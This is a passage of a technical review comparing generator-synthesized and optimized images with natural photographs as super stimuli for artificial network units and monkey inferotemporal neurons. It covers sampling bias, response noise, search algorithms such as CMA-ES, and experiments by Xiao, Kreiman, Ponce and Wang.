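The synthesized image is the same in every row, yet its relative activation nearly doubles as the sample shrinks. A weaker image that scored 35 would be a super stimulus against 10,000 photographs (ratio 1.14) but not against all of ImageNet (ratio 0.86). The estimates rest on one unit and one random draw, so only their general trend can be trusted.

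The best goldfish photograph in a random sample of 10,000 scores 30.67, far below the 40.55 of the best in ImageNet, because the sample contains far fewer goldfish. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the sample includes only about ten photographs from each, while the full dataset has more than a thousand goldfish photographs.

Choosing photographs from only a few categories makes the problem worse. Neuroscientists often work this way, so Xiao and Kreiman also drew samples from 10 randomly chosen categories. For CaffeNet's output units, these samples gave significantly lower maxima than equally large samples from all of ImageNet. For any one output unit, 99 out of 100 such samples would leave out its own category. Xiao and Kreiman acknowledge that experimenters use prior knowledge to choose better categories, but a wrong guess about what a neuron responds to could lead to a similarly poor sample.

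According to the 2019 version, experiments on visual cortex typically use between 100 and 10,000 images, and the strongest response within a random sample of this size is usually well below the ImageNet maximum. An image that evokes a stronger response than a few hundred photographs may therefore still be weaker than many photographs that were not shown. To show that an image exceeds natural images in general, an experiment must find a margin larger than a bigger sample of photographs would plausibly erase.

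*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized an image, without a generator, for a model that predicts activity in the human brain. The image raised the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, to about four times its level for a portrait photograph. The paper describes this as a super-stimulus effect in which optimization finds patterns beyond anything in the natural distribution. But it had only two natural references, the portrait and a line drawing of a face, which are too few to show that no photograph would do as well.

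Even a small sample can support the narrower claim that searching works better than showing more photographs. The goldfish search used 10,000 images and more than doubled the best score from 10,000 random photographs. The best photograph score rises by 4.6 with each tenfold increase in the number of photographs, so matching the search's 72.42 would take about 10 trillion photographs. This extrapolation is too long to be accurate, but it illustrates how slowly random sampling improves.

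### Adding noise to the units

To imitate neurons more closely, Xiao and Kreiman also added artificial noise to network units. They replaced each activation with a random spike count from a Poisson process, a standard model of neural firing, whose mean depended on the true activation. They set the scale so that a photograph that activated a unit about as strongly as the best of 2,500 random ones produced about 20 spikes, as many as a neuron firing at 100 spikes per second would produce in 200 milliseconds. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so this count would typically vary by 4 or 5 spikes.

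The tests under these conditions covered five layers: the four from CaffeNet and the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2. The genetic algorithm still found clear super stimuli in CaffeNet's middle and late layers (p < 10⁻⁵). In CaffeNet's early layer and the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, its images reliably beat 10,000 random photographs but not the best photograph in ImageNet. In CaffeNet's output layer, which contains the goldfish unit, they didn't reliably beat even the random photographs (p = 0.19).

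Xiao and Kreiman also varied the amount of noise. At the highest level they describe, a good photograph produced only 5 spikes, and a unit's responses to the same images correlated at 0.08 across repeated showings. The search still found super stimuli for around half of the units in every layer tested except CaffeNet's output layer. As the noise decreased, the results gradually approached those without noise.

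The 2020 paper did not establish why the output layer did so badly. The 2019 version used raw activations as spike rates and warned that this would favor CaffeNet's lower layers, whose activations tend to be larger, because larger Poisson counts are relatively less noisy. The 2020 simulation set the response to good photographs at about 20 spikes, which should have removed most of this difference, but the output layer still failed.

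Selectivity is a more likely cause. Xiao and Kreiman suggest, when discussing starting images, that deeper units are harder to optimize because they respond to fewer things. The search starts from random codes, whose images look like noise, and most of these probably activate a goldfish unit about equally weakly. The unit's raw output can also be negative, but a spike count can't, so two images with different negative activations would both give no spikes. The algorithm would then have almost no differences to select on in the first generations. Without noise in the responses, it can rank even very weak images correctly and build on small differences.

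If generated images fail to beat the best photograph for a highly selective neuron, the reason may therefore be noise in the responses more than a limit of the generator. The same DeePSiM generator produced super stimuli for CaffeNet's output units when the responses were exact.

### Diffusion generators and newer networks

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Their pictures look far more like photographs than DeePSiM's do. This realism might lower activation, since a generator limited to realistic pictures has less freedom to exaggerate features.

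Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, found that such a generator can still beat photographs. They studied units in the last layer before the classification step of an SE-ResNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion as the generator. For each unit the procedure was as follows:

1. A model that describes images lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the unit most.
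2. Stable Diffusion generates eight pictures of each object from a simple prompt, "a photograph of" followed by the object's name.
3. The prompt whose pictures have the highest average activation becomes the starting point.
4. The program follows the gradient of the unit's activation back through the diffusion steps, and adjusts both the starting array and the numbers that encode the prompt.

The optimized images activated the units more strongly than the best training photographs did. For two units that respond to particular kinds of water, images that Stable Diffusion generated from the plain prompt "water" scored far below those photographs, while optimized images from the same model scored well above them. Stable Diffusion could therefore produce what the units responded to, but "water" was too general a prompt to produce it.

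The optimized pictures also weaken the idea that only strange-looking images can be super stimuli, because they are realistic scenes, each showing the specific kind of water that its unit responds to. However, Augustin and colleagues present examples rather than a count over randomly selected units, so the result doesn't show how often diffusion images beat the best photograph or by how much. They also started from the strongest photographs, whereas Xiao and Kreiman started from random codes. Augustin and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion might fail to produce a concept it had never learned, which would be a shortfall in the generator's range.

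Later methods search for words instead of adjusting the image directly. *DEXTER* (2025) uses gradients to adjust a text prompt until Stable Diffusion's picture strongly activates chosen units of a classifier. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. A language model proposes a concept, a diffusion model draws five pictures of it, and the language model receives the average activation as a score. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a broader concept that covers the best ones so far.

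Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer, so even an early unit can respond to the whole image. For 100 units in each network, they measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture of the chosen concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image. The average AUC was 0.97 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 0.94 for each of two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3.

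These scores are high, but exceeding a typical image's activation is much easier than exceeding the best image's. Almost any goldfish photograph would activate a goldfish unit more than a random ImageNet picture would. A set of ordinary goldfish photographs could therefore have an AUC near 1 even if each had a relative activation well below 1.

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) also includes a vision transformer. Its method, Vis-Lens, converts a photograph into a code in a space where images that strongly activate the chosen unit cluster around one point. It then moves the code toward that point and uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the result, without a separate search for each image. In the examples shown, for a middle-layer unit of a vision transformer and units of a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the new images activated the units more than images from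 BrainACTIV, an earlier diffusion method, did.

However, an image that activates a unit more strongly than another generator's image may still activate it less than the best photograph. For some of the ResNet-50 units, Zhao and Wang also compare the new images with the original photographs, but an image can improve greatly on the photograph it started from and still fall below the strongest one in the dataset. They took their photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet with 34,745 training images, about 2 percent as many as Xiao and Kreiman searched, so even a comparison with the best of these would probably overstate the advantage over natural images. For vision transformers, neither these examples nor the AUC scores show whether a generator's images exceed the best photographs.

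## Artificial networks: generator images against pixel-space optima

Every image a generator can make is also in pixel space, so some pixel-space image must activate a unit at least as strongly as the generator's best. But in side-by-side searches, the image found with the generator can activate the unit much more strongly than the one found in pixel space. Whether it does depends heavily on whether the search can use gradients.

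### Pixels and codes without gradients

In the 2019 version of their study, Xiao and Kreiman ran their genetic algorithm on raw pixels and on the codes of eight DeePSiM generators, each trained to rebuild images from a different layer of CaffeNet. Each search had a limit of 10,000 images. The target units came from three layers of CaffeNet (the early layer conv2, the late layer fc6 and the output layer fc8) and from the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2.

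The pixel search did poorly in most of these layers and matched the generators only in conv2. Generators built on conv4 or later layers did about equally well, except for a somewhat weaker one built on fc8, and beat those built on the earliest layers. Xiao and Kreiman had expected the pixel search to do poorly, and they took its result in conv2 to mean that the preferences of conv2 units are easy to find.

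The comparison may have put the pixel search at a slight disadvantage, because the genetic algorithm used the same settings throughout, including the size and frequency of its random changes. Xiao and Kreiman note that the best settings probably depend on the generator. A change that turns one texture into another in a DeePSiM code only adds noise to a grid of pixels. Better settings probably would not have fixed the pixel search, though, because it has a more basic problem.

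### Why the larger space can lose

Each test of an image returns one number, and a pixel search has far more to find out than a code search has. Take a linear unit that weights all 154,587 pixel values and adds them up, and allow 10,000 tests without noise. Each test reveals the weights along one direction in image space. If every direction is equally likely for the weights beforehand, 10,000 tests capture on average 10,000/154,587, or 6.5 percent, of the squared length of the weight vector. The best image that anyone could construct from this information would have a cosine of about

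√0.065 ≈ 0.25

with the ideal image. For a linear unit the cosine is also the fraction of the maximum reached, so even a perfect strategy would stop at about a quarter of M(X).

Now suppose that the response is linear in a generator's code of 4,096 numbers. Then 4,096 tests determine the response to every code, and the search reaches M(R). Searching the generator's codes gives a higher score than searching pixels whenever the generator's best image scores more than a quarter of the pixel-space maximum, even though pixel space contains that image too. Real units aren't linear, and a genetic algorithm uses its tests much less efficiently than a perfect strategy would, but a pixel search still has far more unknowns to estimate from the same number of tests.

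This also suggests why conv2 was the exception. A conv2 unit in CaffeNet responds only to a patch of 51 by 51 pixels, which has 7,803 values across three color channels. The search ran more tests than there are values in the patch.

The length of the code can't be the whole explanation, though, because the generator built on layer conv4, which puts out 64,896 numbers, did about as well as the one built on fc6, which puts out 4,096. What each number does to the picture must matter too. Changing one entry in a conv4 code alters a whole local pattern, of a kind that later units respond to, while changing one pixel value does almost nothing to a unit in fc8. Some directions in a code may also be irrelevant. Wang and Ponce (2026) found that about 500 directions capture nearly all the variation in the fc6 generator's images, and that moving along the rest barely changes the picture.

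Without a gradient, a pixel search needs thousands of tests to find a change that raises the score. A gradient removes most of this disadvantage, so the pixel search's scores should begin to reflect its access to images the generator cannot make.

### Three kinds of search with gradients

The most direct test would be to run three gradient-based searches on the same units (a free pixel search, a regularized pixel search and a generator search) and report the activation each one reaches. No published study appears to have done this, though some cover parts of the comparison.

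*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* compares free and regularized searches. Its standard method, from Olah and colleagues, treats the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Any image can be written as such a sum, so this changes how the search proceeds but still allows it to reach any image. The new method, MACO, fixes each wave's strength at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the waves' positions. Both methods usually also apply random changes at every step, such as cropping the image or adding noise, to make the images more robust.

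The table shows the activations of output units in FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and a measure of how far the images are from real photographs of the same category.

| Search | Activation | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Waves, no random changes | 12.4 | 735.9 |
| Waves, with random changes | 3.22 | 673.3 |
| MACO, no random changes | 11.7 | 707.3 |
| MACO, with noise | 8.18 | 680.1 |
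| MACO, with noise and cropping | 5.12 | 571.7 |

The first row is the closest to a pixel-space optimum. Adding the random changes reduces its activation by 74 percent. MACO loses less, but its full version, which includes the random changes, reaches only 44 percent of the activation that MACO reaches without them. Comparing a generator's image with a "pixel-space" image from a regularized search may therefore use a baseline only about a quarter as high as it should be.

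Fixing the strength of the waves lowers activation less by comparison. Without random changes, MACO reaches 94 percent of the free search's activation, so an image can share this statistical property of photographs and still drive a unit almost as strongly. Judging by the last column, the image remains far from a photograph in other respects. These results cover one network and only its output units. The benchmark excludes learned generators because they would be bound to score well on its measures of realism.

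*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies 100 features of DINOv3. Each feature is a combination of units that a second network has learned to pick out because it is easier to interpret than a single unit. The paper compares MACO with two generator-based methods, both of which use diffusion models. DiffExplainer adjusts the text prompt given to the diffusion model, while the paper's own method, EnergyDPS, pushes the image toward higher activation at each step of its generation.

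Zhou and colleagues tuned MACO, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer to reach about the same activation as the four strongest ImageNet photographs, so their average activations of 16.51, 16.20 and 15.34 don't rank the methods. The results do show that a diffusion model's realism didn't keep it from reaching the level of the best photographs. At this level, four human raters scored EnergyDPS images 2.92 for interpretability on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.92 for MACO. How high each method could have gone remains unknown, and the comparison didn't include an unconstrained pixel search.

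Their theory does give a reason to expect a price for going higher. Let p be the distribution of natural images, and look for the distribution q that stays as close to p as possible while its average activation is at least m. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x)),

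where β = 0 gives ordinary photographs and a larger β favours images with higher activation. Raising m by a small amount increases the divergence by β times that amount, and β itself grows with m, so each further gain in activation costs more than the one before. If activations across photographs follow a normal distribution, raising the average by k standard deviations costs k²/2. Two standard deviations cost 2 and four cost 8. The formula concerns the average of many images and doesn't say how strongly the single best realistic image can activate a unit.

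The images that a diffusion model makes from text prompts are a subset of all the images it can make, which are in turn a subset of pixel space. The maximum activation can therefore only fall or stay the same with each restriction. *DEXTER* searches through prompts, but for output units it targets the probability computed from the activation, so its scores can't be compared with activations from a pixel search.

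### DeePSiM against BigGAN

Before testing monkeys, Wang and Ponce (2026) compared two generators, DeePSiM and BigGAN, under the same search conditions. In 97,730 runs, they followed the gradient through one generator or the other to excite units in several layers of a ResNet-50 and of a version trained to resist adversarial changes. They varied the search algorithm and step size. DeePSiM reached higher activations in both networks, in every layer tested and with every algorithm. The median activation was 5.22 for DeePSiM and 1.115 for BigGAN.

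The 4.7 to 1 ratio is not a reliable measure of the typical advantage, because the medians pool units whose activations have different scales and include runs with poorly chosen step sizes. The consistency across layers and algorithms is better evidence than the ratio.

Wang and Ponce also ran CMA-ES, which needs no gradient, on both ResNets and on two versions of another network, EfficientNet-B6. They took 50 units from each major layer and repeated each search ten times with each generator. DeePSiM again produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer. The result is most surprising in the final layer, whose units represent ImageNet's categories. BigGAN learned to generate images of exactly these categories, and half of its code specifies the category, but DeePSiM's textures still activated the units more.

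The gap was smaller in the final layers than in earlier ones. BigGAN's images often activated units more strongly at first, and DeePSiM needed more generations to overtake them in deeper layers. Stopping an experiment early could therefore have reversed the result for the same units and generators.

### Whether realism costs activation

The measure by which BigGAN is so much more realistic than DeePSiM is the Fréchet inception distance. To compute it, a researcher feeds two collections of images to a network named Inception and compares the mean and spread of the features it extracts. Zero means that the two collections match on these statistics. Scores for other collections put the two generators in proportion:

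| Collection | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, with ImageNet's category codes | about 10 |
| THINGS, photographs of objects | 21.8 |
| COCO, photographs of everyday scenes | 43.6 |
| BigGAN, with random category codes | about 44 |
| DeePSiM | about 197 |
| Pink noise | about 380 |
| White noise | about 416 |

A search can move between named categories, so BigGAN's score of 44 for random category codes may be more relevant to these experiments than its score of 10. Even at 44, BigGAN's images are about as close to ImageNet as another collection of photographs is. DeePSiM's images are roughly halfway between photographs and noise. However, all the generator scores come from random samples, and the images at the end of a search may be more or less realistic than those samples.

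Wang and Ponce measured DeePSiM's greater flexibility with a reconstruction test. They took 101 random photographs from EcoSet, another image collection, and used gradients to find the code whose image differed least from each one, pixel by pixel. After 401 steps, the median pixel correlation between photograph and reconstruction was 0.89 for DeePSiM and 0.60 for BigGAN. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation between pixels that each reconstruction accounts for, about 79 percent and 36 percent. BigGAN often got the overall colours right but put a single, vaguely human figure in the middle.

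So the less realistic, more flexible generator reached higher activations, as one would expect if realism limits activation. But Wang and Ponce point out that the two generators also differ in architecture, training and type of code, and that they didn't separate these influences.

Contrast is one likely confounder. A DeePSiM search can raise it just by lengthening its codes, but a BigGAN search can't do so as easily because longer codes change the content of the picture, as Wang and Ponce noted in their 2022 study of search algorithms. Part of DeePSiM's advantage may disappear if the final images are compared at equal contrast.

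BigGAN may also be harder to search. Wang and Ponce demonstrated this kind of difficulty with an artificial response function that had a single smooth peak of height 1.0. They put a network between the code and this function and made the network progressively deeper. The network was invertible, so every input, including the best one, had a code that produced it, and the range shortfall was zero. Yet the best score found by either gradient search or CMA-ES fell as the network became deeper. BigGAN is a more complex network than DeePSiM, so it could lose activation in the same way even if it can produce every useful image. The poorer reconstructions may have the same cause, since they also came from a search with a fixed number of steps.

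BigGAN's codes, however, seem well suited to deep units in one respect. Wang and Ponce tried to predict the activations of all 21,096 CaffeNet units from each generator's codes with a linear formula. Predictions from BigGAN's codes improved in deeper layers, while those from DeePSiM's codes were weaker and showed no clear trend. A nearly linear response is easy to maximize, which fits BigGAN's quick start and the narrower gap in deep layers. If deep units really are easier to maximize with BigGAN, its remaining deficit in the final layer is more likely to come from the range of images it can generate.

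The deficit may depend more on the units than on realism. Wang and Ponce link their result to the known tendency of networks trained on ImageNet to rely on texture more than shape. A generator of textures would suit such units well, but a generator of equally unrealistic shapes might not. Neurons in one late visual area of monkeys fired about equally to both generators' images, so photorealism doesn't always lead to a deficit. Realistic images can also produce very high activations in networks. The diffusion images of Augustin and colleagues were realistic and still activated units more strongly than the best training photographs did.

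### How far evolutionary searches fall short

Search shortfall is easier to measure because it only takes a second search with the same generator. *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, an online account of Wang and Ponce's 2022 study, gives a limit of about 3,000 images per session with a neuron, which is fewer than the number of values in a DeePSiM code.

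Wang and Ponce first tested 12 algorithms on units from AlexNet and an adversarially trained ResNet50, with 3,000 images each. They divided every score by the highest that any algorithm had reached for the same unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.70 and a close variant of it 0.68. No other algorithm exceeded 0.36, and drawing random codes gave 0.14. A study using one of the weaker algorithms would therefore have underestimated the activation that the generator could produce by at least 64 percent on average.

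They then compared members of the CMA-ES family with the genetic algorithm from earlier monkey experiments. The table gives AlexNet results, again as fractions of the highest activation known for each unit. "CMA" is the version they later used in monkeys. In the noisy condition, the noise had a standard deviation of half the response, but the scores are the noise-free activations of the images found.

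| Layer | Genetic, no noise | CMA, no noise | Genetic, high noise | CMA, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| conv3 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| conv4 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| conv5 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| fc6 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| fc7 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| fc8 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

CMA scored about two thirds higher than the genetic algorithm overall, with 196.2 percent of its score without noise and 146.4 percent at the highest noise level. Both algorithms did worse in deep layers than in early ones. Wang and Ponce found that the activation of early units depends on few directions in the code, whereas a unit in fc6 to fc8 depends on hundreds or more, which the search must optimize together.

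CMA's success seems to come from the growing length of its codes. A random step of a given size turns a long code through a smaller angle than a short one, and for DeePSiM the angle determines how much the pattern changes. The average angle between codes in the same generation fell from 90 degrees to about 29 over a run, so the search moved from very different pictures to fine adjustments without being programmed to do so. Covariance matrix adaptation, the reshaping of the cloud of sampled codes that gives CMA its name, had little to do with the success. With 4,096 dimensions and so few images, the cloud hardly changed shape, and by the last generation the variance along its longest axis was less than 0.02 percent greater than along its shortest.

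Wang and Ponce built this into a new algorithm, SphereCMA, which keeps the code at a fixed length and shrinks the angle on a schedule. It beat the version used in monkeys by about 7 percent overall. Without noise, it reached 0.87 in fc8, compared with 0.70 for that version. But the fixed length matched the length codes reach by the end of a successful search, so SphereCMA's images had high contrast from the start. Contrast may also account for some of the differences between algorithms.

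CMA's 44 percent advantage in monkeys is close to its 46 percent advantage in networks at the highest noise level. Wang and Ponce ran both algorithms on the same neuron in the same session and mixed the two sets of images, so that a drifting electrode would affect both equally. Of the 14 experiments, they excluded the 2 in which neither algorithm raised the firing rate.

CMA's final score of 0.908 in these experiments is relative to the average firing rate in CMA's own best generation, so it doesn't mean that CMA came within 10 percent of the neuron's maximum. In simulated units, at the noise level that best matches the monkeys' 44 percent, CMA reached only 31 to 57 percent of the highest known activation, depending on the layer. If neurons resemble these units in this respect too, an evolution experiment may miss half or more of the response its generator's images could evoke.

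The super stimuli in the previous section came from a genetic algorithm. In 2020, Xiao and Kreiman compared it with two other gradient-free methods. Without noise, both reached significantly higher activations than the genetic algorithm in fc6, fc8 and the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, though not in conv2 or conv4. The genetic algorithm's noiseless scores in deep layers therefore understate how strongly DeePSiM's images can drive units. With noisy responses, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as either alternative.

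### Starting from the best photographs

A better starting point can also improve a search. For each CaffeNet unit, Xiao and Kreiman ranked all ImageNet photographs by how strongly each one activated the unit, then started the genetic algorithm from the top, middle or bottom 20. To turn a photograph into a code, they either adjusted a code until the generated image matched the photograph's pixels, or used the photograph's activations in CaffeNet's layer fc6, the kind of code the generator learned from.

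They report the gain as the slope of a line through the three median results, which is half the difference between starting from the best and the worst photographs. Doubling the slopes gives the full difference, in units of the best photograph's activation:

| Layer | Gain with codes matched to pixels | Gain with codes from fc6 |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
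| conv4 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| fc6 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| fc8 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Xiao and Kreiman describe the gains in higher layers as slight, which is fair for codes matched to pixels but not for codes from fc6. With fc6 codes, the typical output unit gained 71 percent of the best photograph's activation. For the goldfish unit, whose best photograph scored 40.55, a gain of that size would be almost 29. Starting from middling or poor photographs was no better than starting from random codes, so an ordinary search misses most of this gain.

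Every case used the same generator, so range shortfall cannot explain any of the difference. The gains also show that agreement between searches is weak evidence for range shortfall. Xiao and Kreiman's random starts ended close together, but all of them could still have ended far below what a better start would have reached.

An experimenter may not get the same gain with a neuron, because nobody knows which 20 of 1.4 million photographs excite it most, and because codes from CaffeNet's own fc6 layer are probably especially helpful for exciting CaffeNet's units.

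When Xiao and Kreiman replaced the unit with a score for how closely an image matched a target picture, the genetic algorithm found a recognizable version of the target within 10,000 images. They suggest that the algorithm's results may therefore be a good guide to the true optimum. However, the similarity score improves a little with every step toward the target from anywhere in the space, which may not be true of a highly selective unit's response.

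### Dividing up a shortfall

The gap between a generator image and a pixel-space optimum can reflect an incomplete search as well as the generator's limited range. In Wang and Ponce's tests on fc6 units, CMA, which searched DeePSiM codes without gradients or noise, reached on average 57 percent of the highest known activation. Suppose CMA finds an image that activates an fc6 unit to 10, while a gradient search on pixels finds one that reaches 20. If the CMA search was typical, the generator's best image would activate the unit to at least 10/0.57, or about 17.5. The incomplete search would then account for at least three quarters of the gap, and the generator's limited range for at most a quarter.

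With the genetic algorithm's average of 24 percent, the same calculation gives 42, more than twice the pixel-space optimum. Since M(R) can't exceed M(X), either this search did better than average or the pixel search also fell well short. Averages over ten units can't show what happened in a single case, but these give no reason to attribute the shortfall to the generator.

In these tests with 3,000 images, CMA missed on average at least 16 to 43 percent of the activation that the generator's images could produce, depending on the layer, and at least 43 to 69 percent at the highest noise level. A shortfall of that size reported from a gradient-free search may therefore be due entirely to the search. The loss is probably smaller for searches that follow gradients through the generator, but nobody has measured it on the same scale. A researcher working with a network can easily reduce this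 uncertainty by running the generator search with gradients, starting from the codes of the photographs that activate the unit most, before comparing the result with pixel-space optima.

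## Monkey neurons: evolved images against photographs

Comparisons of generated images with photographs are much less precise for neurons than for network units, because neural responses are noisy and a monkey will look at only a few thousand photographs. Ponce and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 using a DeePSiM generator, and several later sets of experiments follow the same design.

### The experiment

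They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Five of the monkeys had permanently implanted arrays of 32 electrodes, which let the experimenters return to the same site on different days. In the sixth, they inserted electrodes anew each day. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot in the middle of a screen and earned drops of water or juice for doing so. Each experiment began with 40 codes whose images were blurry grey textures, and one generation went like this:

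1. The screen shows each of the 40 images once, for 100 milliseconds, with a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds after it. The image is large enough to cover the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect its firing.
2. The program counts the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, converts the count to a rate, and subtracts the rate from the first 60 milliseconds as background.
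3. The 10 codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation.
4. The program breeds 30 new codes from pairs of parents, favouring parents that scored well. One parent contributes three quarters of the numbers and the other a quarter, and each number then has a 25 percent chance of a random change.

Each experiment ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking. In each generation, Ponce and colleagues mixed in 40 showings of reference pictures from a set of either 108 or 2,550. Most were photographs of faces, body parts, places and other subjects, and some were line drawings. A full run had 10,000 showings each of evolved images and reference pictures.

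Some of the evolved images contained a patch of the same shape just right of centre. Ponce and colleagues attributed it to the generator because it appeared in the same place in various contexts, including some simulated experiments. They found it easy to recognize and disregard.

### How often the evolved images won

To measure progress, the researchers fitted a curve to the mean firing rate across generations. The response to evolved images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, rising by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The response to photographs mostly stayed level or fell slightly, with average changes between −11 and 9 spikes per second.

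The search clearly raised the neurons' responses, but that alone doesn't show that the evolved images were super stimuli, because the search started from grey textures that excite most of these neurons weakly. To test this, Ponce and colleagues compared the highest response to any evolved image with the highest response to any photograph. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the evolved image was higher in 24 of those.

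The other 21 experiments show that a search can raise a neuron's firing rate substantially without producing an image that clearly outdoes a modest set of photographs. The response to evolved images changed significantly in at least 20 of them, so these were not failed searches. Each comparison between the best evolved image and the best photograph rests on two extreme values, which vary a good deal by chance. It could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction, so these results don't show that the two images were equally strong. Some of the experiments might have ended differently with CMA-ES, which later reached higher rates than the genetic algorithm.

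*Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, an earlier version of the study by Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, reports 35 experiments, with results for each monkey. The highest responses are in spikes per second, and the last column counts only significant differences.

| Monkey | Experiments | Highest, evolved | Highest, photographs | Ratio | Wins, evolved to photographs |
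|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri | 15 | 279.0 | 236.6 | 1.18 | 9 to 0 |
| Gu | 4 | 122.4 | 121.4 | 1.01 | 0 to 0 |
| Ge | 6 | 157.0 | 169.9 | 0.92 | 1 to 2 |
| B3 | 4 | 213.1 | 169.9 | 1.25 | 3 to 0 |
| Y1 | 6 | 156.4 | 146.3 | 1.07 | 1 to 0 |

Monkey Ri accounts for 9 of the 14 wins for evolved images. Several experiments also reused sites, so neither the 35 nor the later 46 experiments are independent samples of neurons. The ratios are low compared with the goldfish unit's 1.79, even though that unit was tested on far more photographs. In the examples shown from monkeys Gu and Y1, the photographs came from the set of 108, which should have been the easier set to beat, yet evolved images won only one of the ten experiments in these two monkeys.

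The averages look much more favourable to evolved images, but the mean response to photographs is easy to exceed because most pictures in a mixed set hardly excite a selective neuron. The mean response to evolved images differed significantly from the mean response to photographs in 32 of the 35 experiments, and was about twice as high in monkey Ri.

*Seeing Context* (Xiao, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of the published study's lead authors, describes 50 further sessions in two monkeys. The best evolved image excited the neuron more than the best photograph in only 14 of these sessions (28 percent), compared with 24 of 46 experiments (52 percent) in the published study. The difference may lie in the neurons, because the electrodes in the later sessions were all in the central part of inferotemporal cortex, whereas monkey Ri's were in the posterior part. It may also lie in how the two studies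 measured the best response. Either way, the published rate is not one to expect of inferotemporal neurons in general.

### Neuron Ri-10 and site Ge-7

Evolved images outperformed photographs most clearly in Ri-10, a neuron in monkey Ri. At first it responded more to the photographs than to the grey textures. Over 210 generations, its response to evolved images rose by 51.5 spikes per second, while its response to photographs fell by 15.5. The search ended with a brown object topped by a smaller, round, pinkish-brown region with several dark spots, on a plain background. Two more searches on other days produced similar objects, always left of centre. The electrodes were in the right half of the brain, which mainly processes the left half of the visual field.

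Ponce and colleagues retested neuron Ri-10 two days later with the best image from each generation and 2,550 photographs. It responded most to the late evolved images. Among the photographs, it responded best to monkeys. Five of the top ten showed a monkey's head and torso, and those that drew the weakest responses showed inanimate or straight-edged objects. For this retest in monkey Ri, the preprint gives a highest average response of 130.3 spikes per second for the evolved images and 104.2 for the photographs, a relative activation of 1.25.

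Because these are fresh measurements, they are better evidence than any comparison made during a search. The maximum of many noisy averages is still somewhat too high, but here that bias favors the photographs, because there were about 12 times as many of them and so more chances for one to average high by chance.

At Ge-7, a site in monkey Ge, the strongest responses were instead to photographs of an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys every day, wearing the laboratory's protective mask and gown. These responses exceeded the response to the best evolved image by about 4 spikes per second, or 3.7 percent of the site's maximum rate. The evolved images somewhat resembled the masked worker, so the search had apparently found the right features.

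The result is close enough to call a tie. In the preprint's figures for this retest, the best photograph evoked 87.0 spikes per second and the best evolved image 83.5, a difference smaller than the standard error of either value. If the evolved image did fall short, DeePSiM may have been unable to generate a better one, since it does not produce realistic people, or the genetic algorithm may have missed a better code. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ponce and colleagues argue that the evolved image is still useful because it isolates the shapes that excited the site, without the rest of the photograph.

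### What single showings do to the comparison

Apart from these retests, the comparisons of maxima used responses to single showings of images. Ponce and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the responses. To test each difference, they pooled all the responses in an experiment, drew two random samples from the pool and measured the difference between the samples' maxima. They also showed as many evolved images as photographs, so neither set had more chances overall to produce a high maximum by chance.

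However, the strongest evolved images had more chances than the strongest photographs to produce a high response through noise. In a full run with the set of 108, each photograph appears about 93 times. Suppose that the best photograph has a true rate of 100 spikes per second, the others are far weaker, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the 93 responses to the best photograph will then be about 150 on average. Suppose also that every evolved image in the last 100 generations has a true rate of 100. Those images are shown 4,000 times in total, and the highest response among them will be about 172. The evolved images would appear 15 percent stronger, although none of them has a higher true rate than the photograph.

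The pooled test doesn't remove this bias. It checks whether both sets of responses could have come from the same distribution, and in the example they didn't, because the evolved set contained many more strong images. A significant result may therefore mean that the search produced many strong images, not that its best image drives a stronger response than the best photograph. Monkey Ri's ratio of 1.18 is close to what the example gives with no true difference, although the actual bias depends on the noise and on how many photographs come near the best. The retest of Ri-10 mostly avoids this bias, so its result of 1.25 deserves more weight than the 24 wins.

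### Adaptation and repeated exposure

Neurons often fire less when the same picture is repeated, an effect known as repetition suppression. Xiao cites this effect as the reason Ri-10's response to photographs fell. Repetition suppression could favour the evolved images, because the same photographs were shown repeatedly while three quarters of the evolved images in each generation were new.

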